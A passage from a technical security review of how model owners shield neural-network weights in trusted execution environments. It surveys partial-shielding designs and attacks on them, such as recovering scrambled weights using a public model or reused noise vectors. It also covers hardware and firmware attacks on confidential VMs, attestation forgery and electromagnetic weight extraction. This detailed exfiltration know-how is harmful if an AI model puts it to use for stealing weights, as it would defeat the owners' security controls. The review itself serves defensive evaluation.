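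Other designs protect the first layers, a random selection of layers or the largest weights. Most leave the remaining weights unprotected on the GPU, but SOTER, which selects layers at random, multiplies the weights of the other layers by a secret number. Their designers generally assumed that an attacker would still have to train the missing part, and showed in experiments that the resulting copies were poor.

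### Masked inputs

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) instead sends all the matrix multiplications to the GPU, but with disguised inputs. In the first layer of the earlier toy network, for example, the weights form the table W, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), and the input is x = (2, 1).

1. Before the input arrives, the TEE chooses a random mask r = (5, 4), computes Wr = (6, 7) and stores the result.
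2. When the input arrives, the TEE sends the GPU x + r = (7, 5).
3. The GPU returns W(x + r) = (9, 8).
4. The TEE subtracts the stored (6, 7) and gets (3, 1), which is Wx.

The TEE then applies the activation function and repeats the procedure for the next layer with a new mask. Slalom rounds all values to whole numbers and keeps only their remainders after division by a large prime. If r is uniformly random among these remainders, x + r is too, so it gives the GPU no information about x.

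The TEE must never reuse a mask. If the same r hid two inputs x and x′, an observer could subtract one message from the other and get x − x′.

Slalom also checks the GPU's answers, which matters for extraction because an attacker can alter a result and learn from how the TEE responds. The TEE secretly picks random numbers, say s = (1, 2), and computes in advance the combination of W's rows that s describes:

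1 × (2, −1) + 2 × (−1, 3) = (0, 5)

For the correct answer (3, 1), the same combination of outputs gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, which matches 0 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 5 from the input. A false answer of (4, 1) would give 6 and fail. The check needs only one multiplication for each input and output value.

With both masking and checking, networks ran 4 to 11 times as fast under Slalom as they did entirely inside SGX. This figure excludes the preparation. Computing Wr takes as much work as the layer itself, so the TEE has to do it when it would otherwise be idle.

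Slalom hides the input but not the model. The GPU multiplies by the weight matrix W, so it must have W. Tramèr and Boneh state that their design gives the model no privacy from the server. They intended it for public models and for servers that own the model.

### Scrambled weights

To hide W as well, the TEE can give the GPU a scrambled version. Suppose the owner doubles the first row of W, triples the second and swaps them. The GPU then holds the rows (−3, 9) and (4, −2). For x = (2, 1) it returns (3, 6). The TEE swaps these numbers to get (6, 3), then divides them by 2 and 3 to get the correct result, (3, 1). The TEE can also mask the input, as in Slalom.

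Unscrambling has to take much less computation than the original multiplication, or there would be no reason to use the GPU. Designers therefore use simple operations such as reordering, scaling and adding a structured mask. These operations leave patterns that an attacker can look for.

### The public original

The main objection to partial shielding is that many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker can start from the public original.

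When a design exposes whole layers, the attacker copies them into the public model, keeps the public version of the hidden layers and trains the result on a few queries. When a design scrambles the weights, the attacker can use the public model to unscramble them. Suppose the public version of the toy layer has the rows (2.1, −0.9) and (−1.1, 2.9). Scaling a row changes its length but not its direction, which the attacker can compare using the cosine of the angle between two rows:

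cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical. The scrambled row (4, −2) scores 0.998 against the first public row and −0.74 against the second, so it must come from the first. The scrambled row is 1.96 times as long as that public row, and dividing it by 1.96 gives about (2.04, −1.02), very close to the secret (2, −1).

Li and colleagues tested five earlier designs against an attacker who had the public model, using 20 combinations of five image classifiers and four datasets. The attacker could query the protected model with fewer examples than 1% of the training set's size, and received only labels. The middle column below gives the stolen copies' average accuracy as a multiple of the accuracy achieved against full shielding. The last column gives the copy's accuracy in one of the 20 combinations.

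| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy relative to full shielding | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.57 times | 81.6% |
| ShadowNet | Activation functions and the key to scrambled weights | 4.56 times | 78.5% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 4.27 times | 70.1% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the rest scaled by a secret number | 4.20 times | 79.3% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.10 times | 78.0% |
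| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.85 times | 74.8% |
| TEESlice | All privately trained weights | 1.32 times | 10.9% |
| Full shielding | Whole model | 1.00 | 15.4% |

The five earlier designs gave almost no protection. ShadowNet did worst, because the attacker could recover 95% of its scrambled weights by using the public model.

The size of these multiples depends on the small number of queries. With so few, copies of fully shielded models were often little better than guesses, so any extra information made a large difference. An attacker with more queries would do better against full shielding too. The comparison with no protection does not have this weakness, and most copies of partly shielded models were nearly as good as an unprotected model.

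Protecting more layers helps, but an owner cannot easily tell how many are enough. To match full shielding, the TEE had to do an average of 83% of the computation when it protected the last layers and 94% when it protected the first. For AlexNet with its last layers protected, the share was 39% on one dataset and 100% on another. Li and colleagues found no way to predict this share without carrying out the attack.

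### Small private slices

They attribute the earlier designs' failures to dividing the model after training all of it on private data, when private information may already have spread to every layer. TEESlice divides the model first. It uses a public model as a fixed backbone and trains small additional layers, called slices, on the private data. It then removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

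The backbone's matrix multiplications run on the GPU, and the slices and activation functions run in the TEE, so the exposed weights are the public ones, which the attacker already has. Like Slalom, TEESlice also masks all traffic. Without masks, an observer could collect a slice's inputs and outputs and solve for its weights.

On average, the slices needed 3.4% of the original model's computation. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, throughput rose from 7.7 images per second in the enclave to 64 with TEESlice. Li and colleagues report larger gains for other models, but they used ResNet-18 as the backbone for all of them, so part of the gain for a large model such as VGG-16 comes from replacing it with a smaller one. Most of TEESlice's running time went on computing the slices and moving data. The GPU accounted for only about 3%, so a faster one would hardly help.

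TEESlice protects models well, but the evidence that it is equivalent to full shielding, as Li and colleagues claim, is mixed. Copies of models protected by TEESlice were more accurate than copies of fully shielded models in 15 of the 20 combinations. On the STL10 dataset, they reached 24 to 36% accuracy, compared with 15 to 22% under full shielding. Both were far less accurate than the original models, which scored between 76% and 90%. The gap between the two protections may exist because the attacker started from a different network in each case, rather than because TEESlice leaked anything. A separate test with up to 30,000 queries found no statistically significant difference.

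For language models, the slices can be the small sets of weights that LoRA adds. Masking is harder here because attention multiplies two intermediate results together. Suppose they are 3 and 4, with masks 5 and 6. The GPU computes

(3 + 5) × (4 + 6) = 80

To recover 3 × 4 = 12, the TEE has to subtract 3 × 6, 5 × 4 and 5 × 6. It can compute only 5 × 6 in advance, because the other two products depend on the input. For whole matrices, computing those two takes at least as much work as the original multiplication. Li and colleagues replace some of the attention layers with a simpler kind that avoids this problem but tends to be less accurate.

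The evidence for language models is limited. The paper describes the method as scalable to large language models, but its tests used vision transformers and BART, a text model much smaller than current ones. On three text tasks, copies of the protected BART averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% under full shielding and 81.5% without protection.

### The most revealing tensors

TEESlice requires the owner to train the model in a particular way. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, start from a finished model and look for the tensors (individual tables of weights) that would help a thief most. They score each tensor as

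training importance × (1 − cos(a, b))

The first factor estimates how much changes to the tensor's weights reduced the error in training. In the second factor, a and b are maps of the image regions that influence the private and public models at that tensor. If the maps are identical, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero. Hiding such a tensor would achieve little, because the thief can take a similar one from the public model.

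TensorShield then simulates an attack to decide how many of the highest-scoring tensors to protect. The owner sets a limit, for example that the stolen copy may be at most one percentage point more accurate than it would be under full shielding. Sun and colleagues report that TensorShield protects the model almost as well as full shielding and runs 5.9 times as fast on average as designs that protect every layer.

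This is better evidence than an untested rule such as "protect the last layers", because the simulated attacker has the public model and the exposed weights. But it shows only that one kind of attack fails. The exposed tensors have still been through private training, so a better attack might extract more from them. TensorShield also leaves some critical tensors outside the TEE in scrambled form when that is faster, so its security depends partly on the scrambling.

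### Noise from a small fixed set

Masks are secure only if they are random and the TEE uses each one once, which takes substantial computing resources for a language model. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) studied shortcuts meant to reduce this demand. Their main example was TransLinkGuard, which secretly reorders a language model's weights. The TEE masks the input to one large matrix in each layer and reorders it to match.

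For the 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA-3, computing the effect of one new mask took the TEE about 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. The shortcut is to prepare a small set of noise vectors, for example ten, and store their effects. For each input, the TEE mixes the ten in new random proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

The effect of m is the same mixture of the ten stored effects, which takes only 0.23 milliseconds to compute.

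The shortcut relies on random proportions to make each mask random, but every mask lies in the same ten-dimensional part of a 14,336-dimensional space. An example with three dimensions and a single noise vector shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker feeds the TEE zeros and gets back pure noise, say (4, 4, 0), so all the noise must be a multiple of (1, 1, 0). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and receives (7, 7, 1). Subtracting 7 × (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0, 1), so the secret order moves the first position to the third.

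The real attack works the same way, using slightly more than ten inputs of zeros and then one input for each of the 14,336 positions. Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order for one layer of the LLaMA model in about 6.2 minutes, and for one layer of a 405-billion-weight model in about 101 minutes. An attacker can repeat this for each layer to obtain the exact weights without a public original. The reconstructed 8-billion-weight model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18.

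These attacks ran on a simulation of the protocol and affect only implementations that use a fixed set of noise vectors. Saini and colleagues argue that any fast implementation would need a fixed set. They also found the same weakness in how SOTER checks the GPU. SOTER builds its hidden test questions from a fixed set of ten, so an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify all other results.

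Using more noise vectors makes the attack take longer, and mixing a random subset each time means the attacker needs more samples, but both versions still failed completely. Computing new noise for every input fixes the flaw, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first token rose from 3.6 to 187 seconds.

Preparing one-time masks in advance, as Slalom does, would shorten the wait, but the TEE would still do the same amount of work. Each mask and its effect together contain 14,336 + 4,096 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes at four bytes each. Over 32 layers, that is 2.4 megabytes per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would use 2.4 gigabytes of masks, and the TEE would need about 37 minutes to prepare them at the measured speed. This might suit a device that answers a few questions a day, but not a busy service.

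### Directions that survive scrambling

After researchers showed that scaled and reordered weight vectors keep their directions, a 2025 scheme called ArrowCloak tried to hide the directions too. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each weight vector before scaling and reordering them. The TEE can remove the effect with little computation because it has to multiply the input by only one additional vector.

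*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke ArrowCloak. The scheme changes each vector's direction to hide where the vector came from, but it shifts every vector along the same line, v. If v pointed along the third axis of a three-dimensional space, for example, the mask would change the third number in each vector and leave the first two intact. In a layer with 768 dimensions, an attacker can still use 767.

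The attacker finds the direction v with a standard method for detecting patterns that many vectors share, removes it, matches the resulting vectors to those of the public model, and estimates the remaining scaling factors. The attack needs no queries. In six tests, Liu and colleagues matched at least 99.92% of the vectors correctly. Their copies of three classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5% of test inputs.

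ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they rewrote their scheme to resemble that problem, which doesn't rule out an easier way to break ArrowCloak.

Using more mask vectors weakens the attack. With 64 of them, the copy of a text classifier agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, no better than guessing between two classes, although the attacker still matched almost every vector. But the correction then becomes too expensive. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, it takes

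2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432

multiplications per token, while the layer itself takes only 768² = 589,824. The TEE would do less work if it ran the layer on its own.

The weakness is not specific to ArrowCloak. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes fits one formula:

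W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a small share of the weights, L adds a mask built from a few vectors, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. Each scheme uses one or more of these operations and wrongly assumes that they will hide the columns' directions. None of the operations mixes columns with one another, and S and L leave most of each column's direction intact.

Their attack uses the public model, queries amounting to at most 1% of the training data and several scrambled versions of the same weights. Some schemes supply these versions themselves, because they change their keys regularly as a precaution. By comparing four versions, the attacker can separate the mask from the weights. Across ten combinations of model and task, the copies had the following average accuracy:

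| Protection | Operations | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% |
| LoRO | Mask built from a few vectors | 90.6% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 90.6% |
| NNSplitter | Changes to a few weights | 90.5% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| ArrowCloak | Mask, scaling and reordering | 90.3% |
| All four operations together | Everything in the formula | 90.0% |
| Full shielding | – | 62.5% |

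The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models, but the algebra behind the attack does not depend on size.

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing both the rows and the columns, so that each exposed column combines several original ones. Against this version, the copies averaged 62.2%, about the same as under full shielding. One protected block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU worked for only about 5 of those milliseconds, so the prototype is far from efficient.

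The average also hides some failures. For one model and task, the copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% under full shielding. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues used their existing attack without adapting it to the new defence, and they do not claim that the defence is secure in general. ArrowCloak also resisted the attack it was designed to stop.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) splits up the filters of convolutional networks to try to hide their directions. Suppose a filter is (5, 2). The owner chooses a shared piece P = (4, −6) and a secret coefficient of ½, subtracts ½P from the filter, and exposes the remainder (3, 5) along with P. For the input (1, 2), the GPU computes 13 from the remainder and −8 from P. The TEE then computes 13 + ½ × (−8) = 9, the same result as the original filter. MirageNet also adds decoy filters and shuffles the order of everything exposed to the GPU.

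Zheng and colleagues report that existing attacks did no better than guessing. Their abstract reports 16% less overhead than similar schemes, but that figure is still marked for replacement with the actual value, so it is not usable evidence.

MirageNet's published algorithm may also have the same kind of weakness as ArrowCloak, because it subtracts the same combination of shared pieces from every filter in a layer. A second filter (1, 4) would become (−1, 7), and the two exposed filters would differ by (4, −2), just as the originals do. Shuffling and decoys make it harder to find the right filters to compare, but an attacker who found them could cancel the mask by subtracting one from the other. Neither of the attacks from August and September 2026 was tested on MirageNet, so this is an inference from its algorithm.

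### What a partial design has to show

Shielding part of a model can be as secure as shielding all of it if everything exposed outside the TEE would look the same whatever the private weights were. Data-oblivious computation has to pass the same test, but only for memory accesses and branches, whereas here the test covers all exposed weights and traffic. The attacker may know the public model and the answers to permitted queries.

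DarkneTZ and TensorShield cannot meet this condition, because they expose weights that private training has changed. The scrambling schemes might meet it in principle, but none has a valid proof, and attacks show that several fail to meet it. TEESlice meets it if the positions and sizes of the slices need not be secret and the TEE never reuses a mask. Like the other designs, it also assumes that the TEE has no side channels.

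Without a proof, the claim that protecting part of a model is enough rests on experiments, which need a stronger attacker than most designers have used. The attacker should know the design, have the public model from which the protected one was derived, record many runs and adapt the attack to the defence. Results should be compared with full shielding under the same number of queries, separately for each model and task. Speed measurements should include the time needed to prepare the masks.

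Even when it works, a design like TEESlice suits only owners who fine-tuned a public model, because it protects what fine-tuning adds. A company that trained its model from scratch has no public backbone to leave outside the TEE, so all of its weights would have to go inside. On a server with GPU confidential computing, such a company can shield the whole model and, with well-adapted software, often lose only a few percent of its throughput. Partial shielding is therefore mainly useful for fine-tuned models on customers' own devices.

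## What can a well-funded adversary inside a datacenter do?

A cloud operator can read and change the memory of a confidential VM on an unpatched AMD server using software alone. An operator with a few minutes' access to the hardware and $159 worth of parts can also break into confidential VMs on Intel servers. Another physical attack steals a key used to authenticate attestation reports, which an attacker could use to have a model's weights sent to an unprotected machine. Several published attacks have achieved the hardest part of taking a large model's weights from a protected server, but none has taken the weights themselves.

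Data-oblivious code does not stop these attacks, because the operator reads the data directly, steals a key or forges the attestation that a TEE is present. In TDXRay and HyperTheft, the operator had to infer secrets from side-channel traces.

### Hypervisor control

Three attacks published in 2026 break AMD's SEV-SNP and require only control of the hypervisor, which every cloud operator has.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) showed that the host can corrupt a program while it runs inside the VM. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor keeps a pointer to the top of it. The host can shift this pointer by changing an undocumented processor setting. The program then reads the wrong value or continues in the wrong place. If it has just checked a password, for example, it may read some other number as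 the result and let the adversary in.

The researchers' institute, CISPA, lists successful attacks on the remote-login program OpenSSH, the administrator command sudo and RSA keys. An adversary who can run code with full privileges inside the VM could also copy the weights, because that code runs within the trusted boundary. The flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. To exploit it, the hypervisor's code has to run on the same physical core as the victim, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. AMD has released microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) that fixes the flaw.

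*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that makes the security processor, which measures and manages confidential VMs, work with outdated data. Processor cores keep recent values in their caches, and the security processor normally receives the latest copy. The attack uses a setting that makes the security processor bypass the caches and access main memory directly. When the cores later empty their caches, the old values overwrite whatever the security processor has written.

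Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the guest context page, where the security processor stores a VM's fingerprint and settings. They turned on debug mode, a development feature that lets the hypervisor have a VM's memory decrypted. This gave them read and write access to a VM that had passed attestation. The attack always worked on the two processors they tested, a Zen 4 and a Zen 5, and did not depend on the software inside the VM. AMD accepted that the flaw was within its threat model and issued an advisory.

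Skyfall, an attack made public in November, reads data left in a processor's cache. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of an address to predict which cache slot holds the data it needs, but different addresses can have the same hash. According to *SKYFALL* (2026), privileged software can choose an address with the same hash as the address of protected data, and recover that data before the processor finishes checking the full address. The researchers used this method to extract the state of a confidential VM. Skyfall does not let the host change memory or forge reports.

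The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD lists a microcode fix for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and that it planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

Intel's software has flaws too. On 11 November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products, including critical ones in the software for TDX. Some of the 200 still had no fix.

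### Firmware control

An operator who also controls the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server, can interfere before the protection is in place. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, so the attack falls within its threat model.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. During startup, the security processor fills in this table, and an internal network called the Infinity Fabric carries its writes to memory. The UEFI sets some of the network's routing rules and is then supposed to have them locked. In the attack, a modified UEFI left the rules unlocked, and the hypervisor redirected the writes. The startup procedure reported success, but the table in memory was still the hypervisor's own version.

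The hypervisor could then overwrite any VM's guest context page. This page is encrypted, so the hypervisor cannot simply write "debug on". It can change the ciphertext, however, and the altered block then decrypts to random bits. The debug bit has a probability of ½ of coming out as 1, so the expected number of attempts is

1 / ½ = 2

In 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.59 milliseconds. The VM could not detect the failed attempts. It also would not detect the change to debug mode, because attestation normally happens once, at the beginning.

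Schlüter and colleagues forged attestation in a similar way. They started a genuine VM, saved its encrypted fingerprint, and copied it into the context page of a VM with altered software. In every attempt, the altered VM then received a validly signed report with the genuine fingerprint.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fixed firmware for the EPYC 9005 series to 26 November 2025, before the public disclosure in April 2026. A model owner still has to check that the operator has installed it. The attestation report contains the firmware version, and the forgery replaced only the fingerprint, so an owner who requires the fixed version should be able to reject vulnerable machines.

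Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich, also corrupts the Infinity Fabric's routing, sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the adversary controls instead of to memory (*Mior*, 2026). The startup checks succeed, but critical protections remain uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation. AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, but it scheduled the platform firmware for December, a month after the attack became public.

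Some motherboards reject modified firmware because they start only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. But Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers often use custom motherboards, so the manufacturer's signature may offer little protection against the provider. They tested Fabricked on their own motherboard and did not try it on a rented cloud server, partly because they might have disabled the machine.

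They also describe a problem with disclosing such flaws. Cloud providers need to know about a flaw early so they can install the patch, but in confidential computing they are also the potential attackers. Their customers, the potential victims, find out later.

Most of these software attacks target AMD, but that does not show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's equivalent checks but found them proprietary and undocumented. Google reviewers considered malicious UEFI firmware on TDX and found no weakness, although they also complained about missing specifications and source code. Staleus cannot apply to TDX because Intel's design does not rely on a separate security processor.

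### Brief physical access

The cheapest physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They work because the processor cannot tell whether encrypted data is current, a weakness called lack of freshness. If an adversary stops the processor from overwriting an old ciphertext, or puts one back later, the processor decrypts it to the old value without an error.

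Battering RAM, from autumn 2025, demonstrated this on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Its interposer costs less than $50 and makes two addresses point to the same memory cell, so the adversary can capture ciphertext and put it back later. The processor checks for duplicate addresses when it starts, but the interposer creates them afterwards. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack could read and write SGX enclave memory and forge SEV-SNP attestation.

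Newer servers use DDR5 memory, on which that trick is impractical. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) instead built an interposer that exploits the memory's error handling to make the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding development and labour.

The adversary needs one short visit to install the device and otherwise works through software, with control of the hypervisor and BIOS. The attack affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the current version of Intel SGX.

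The researchers demonstrated two outcomes on TDX. Both start when Intel's trusted software tries to clear a new page of the tables that translate a VM's memory addresses. The interposer drops these writes, so entries the adversary prepared earlier stay in place. The adversary's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory.

- With the default memory protection, the adversary corrupts the victim VM's settings until debug mode turns on, again with a 50% chance per attempt. The hypervisor copies the victim's decrypted memory and restores the original settings, so the victim continues to run and its attestation still looks correct.
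- The adversary starts a VM with malicious software and overwrites its fingerprint with that of an approved program. The processor then signs a report for the approved program.

TDX has a stronger protection mode that detects some changes to memory. It prevents the first outcome but not the second, because there the adversary changes only data encrypted under its own VM's key. Even with this mode on, an owner who relied on such a report to release a weight key would give the key to the malicious program.

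Battering RAM concludes that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption, according to The Hacker News (2025). DDRop exploits the same missing guarantee, so a patch that blocks one use of dropped writes would not fix the underlying weakness.

### Stealing keys from memory traffic

WireTap and its successor, TEE.fail, only record the traffic between processor and memory, but deterministic encryption lets them learn secrets from it.

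| | WireTap | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment | About $1,000 | Less than $50 |
| What the interposer does | Records ciphertext | Redirects memory accesses |
| Weakness it exploits | Equal values have equal ciphertexts | Old ciphertext still decrypts |
| Result | Forged SGX attestation | Access to SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 |

Randomised encryption with a freshness check, as in the first generation of SGX, would stop both attacks.

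In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues brought WireTap's method to DDR5. They recorded memory traffic for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The attack mainly requires that the adversary can insert the interposer and control the operating system's kernel. The equipment could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers altered the kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also used the kernel to pause the protected program and force its data out of the processor's caches. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the attack as taking three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which makes them easier to notice than DDRop.

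The target was a program that signs data. For each signature, it uses a new secret number k, which it processes a few bits at a time. For every group of bits, it selects a value from a small table. Suppose the groups are two bits long and the table's four entries have these ciphertexts:

| Bits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | A | B | C | D |

An observer who sees the selected values appear as D, B, A knows that k consists of the bits 11, 01, 00. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the program still has to store the selected value.

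A single signature can then be enough to calculate the private key. In the common ECDSA method, a signature satisfies

s = (z + r × d) / k

where d is the private key, z is a hash of the signed message, and r and s make up the signature. The calculation uses whole-number remainders. Anyone who has the message and signature knows z, r and s, so once k is known, the only unknown is d.

Chuang and colleagues obtained different results on the three companies' products:

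- On Intel servers, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The server had all security updates and Intel's full trusted status. With this key, they could create their own signing keys and forge any report on any computer.
- On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library, OpenSSL, running in a confidential VM, even with the option that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor turned on. These were the program's keys, not the key AMD uses to sign attestation reports.
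- For NVIDIA, they presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and combined it with a forged Intel report. They did not break into the GPU or read its memory.

The NVIDIA demonstration ran two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE. Both used dstack, Phala's tool for running software in TDX, and both passed the check for GPU confidential computing. The GPU's report proved that a protected GPU existed somewhere, but because the Intel report was forged, there was no assurance that the GPU was attached to the machine in question.

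### Why one attestation key can be worth more than one page

An adversary who steals one certification key could expose a whole model, whereas a single leaked memory page reveals almost nothing of it. A 4-kilobyte page holds 2,048 weights at two bytes each, and a model with 70 billion weights fills about 34 million such pages.

A thief with Intel's certification key for one machine could use an ordinary computer to complete Pattern Labs and Anthropic's key-release procedure with a forged report. The report would carry a valid signature and the approved fingerprint, so the key management service would send the weight key. The thief could then decrypt the stored weights, which a host operator can copy from disk.

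The thief gets an exact copy of the model without needing to attack a GPU, watch memory accesses or send any queries. If the procedure also requires a GPU report, the thief can try to borrow one, as Chuang and colleagues did.

An adversary can also get a certification key from a server outside the datacenter where the model runs. They can buy a server of an accepted type and extract its key in private, with as much time and equipment as necessary. Guards and locked racks around the model owner's servers would not prevent this.

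Chuang and colleagues recommend that the owner either require proof that a machine is in a secure location or release secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. With such a list, a key stolen from any other server is useless, so the thief would have to get at a listed machine, where physical security helps.

### Attestation relay

A genuine attestation report can also mislead its recipient. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for secure websites. An adversary can divert the connection so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one.

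The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

A model owner who sent a weight key over such a connection could deliver it to the wrong machine. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic procedure should be harder to exploit, because the service encrypts the weight key with a public key contained in the signed report, so someone who diverted the reply would still need the matching private key. This is an inference from the design, and the protection fails if the adversary can read that private key from the VM's memory, as Fabricked, Staleus and DDRop would allow.

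Part of the problem is that attestation verifies a server's software but not its location, so a server in the adversary's own building can produce the same kind of report as one in a guarded datacenter.

### Laboratory access and electromagnetic emissions

A GPU emits weak radio signals that vary with the data it processes. Encrypting memory does not prevent this, because the GPU computes on unencrypted weights. Oblivious code does not prevent it either, because the same instruction can produce different signals for different numbers.

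*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) measured these signals at close range and from a distance. Neither experiment involved a TEE or a datacenter GPU.

The close-range target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer with an exposed chip, running a two-layer image network. The researchers placed a probe just above the chip and recovered all 288 of the first layer's 8-bit weights. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 100,000 in one passage and 300,000 in another, compared with millions in earlier work.

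The improvement came from a better prediction of the GPU's power use. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and in this network each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. Earlier attacks predicted the signal of one thread and treated the others as noise. Horvath and colleagues added up the predictions for all 16 results:

P = Σ HD(sᵢ, sᵢ′)

Here sᵢ is the old value in a storage location, sᵢ′ is the new one, and HD counts the bits that differ between them. The adversary then tests every possible weight against the recordings, as in the power attacks described earlier. In one example, combining three moments at which the GPU used the same weight reduced the number of required recordings to about 10,000.

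The attack required the researchers to choose the inputs. Each result mixed four weights, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. Users of a language model cannot set inputs to zero in this way, because the model converts their text into fixed lists of numbers.

For the long-distance test, the researchers ran the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres away, and then 100 centimetres away, behind glass. Each result depended on eight weights. They assumed they already knew seven and tried to identify the eighth among 5,106 possible values.

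From 100 centimetres, they used 4,000 inputs and recorded each one 500 times, for a total of two million recordings. They tried this on one weight in each of three tables:

| Table in the first layer | Position of the correct value among 5,106 candidates |
|---|---|
| Query | 1st |
| Key | 5th |
| Value | 12th |

Random guessing would place the correct value around 2,550th on average, so the signals contain information about the weights. But the attack fully identified only one of the three weights, even with seven neighbours known in advance.

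Without that knowledge, the adversary would also have to guess the combined contribution of the other seven weights, which takes up to 32 bits. A weight with 5,106 possible values adds about 12 bits, so the adversary would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations per weight. The contribution of the other seven would also have to stay constant while the eighth input varied, which is very difficult because a language model's embeddings are fixed.

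Horvath and colleagues consider the long-distance attack impractical for now and describe extracting a full model as an open challenge. A more realistic target might be a public model fine-tuned with LoRA, where only a small set of weights is private. Metal shielding would block the long-distance attack. An adversary at close range can remove the shield, so the owner would need to disguise the intermediate values or shuffle the order of operations.

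### Which attacks could take a large model?

None of these studies extracted the weights of a large model. They differ greatly in how much work would remain:

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers showed | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Running code inside a VM | Microcode released |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reading and changing VM memory | AMD advisory issued |
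| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Reading VM state | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | Reading and changing VM memory; forged attestation | Firmware available since late 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reading and changing VM memory; forged attestation | Security firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
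| Battering RAM | Host software and brief physical access | Reading and changing SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation | Needs redesigned memory encryption |
| DDRop | Hypervisor, BIOS and brief physical access | Reading TDX memory; forged attestation | Underlying weakness remains |
| WireTap | Physical access to the memory bus | Forged SGX attestation | Underlying weakness remains |
| TEE.fail | Kernel and physical access to the memory bus | Stolen Intel certification key; workloads outside a TEE | Microcode cannot fix it |
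| Kraken | Equipment beside the GPU | 288 weights of a small network; one weight of a language model | Shielding stops the long-distance version |

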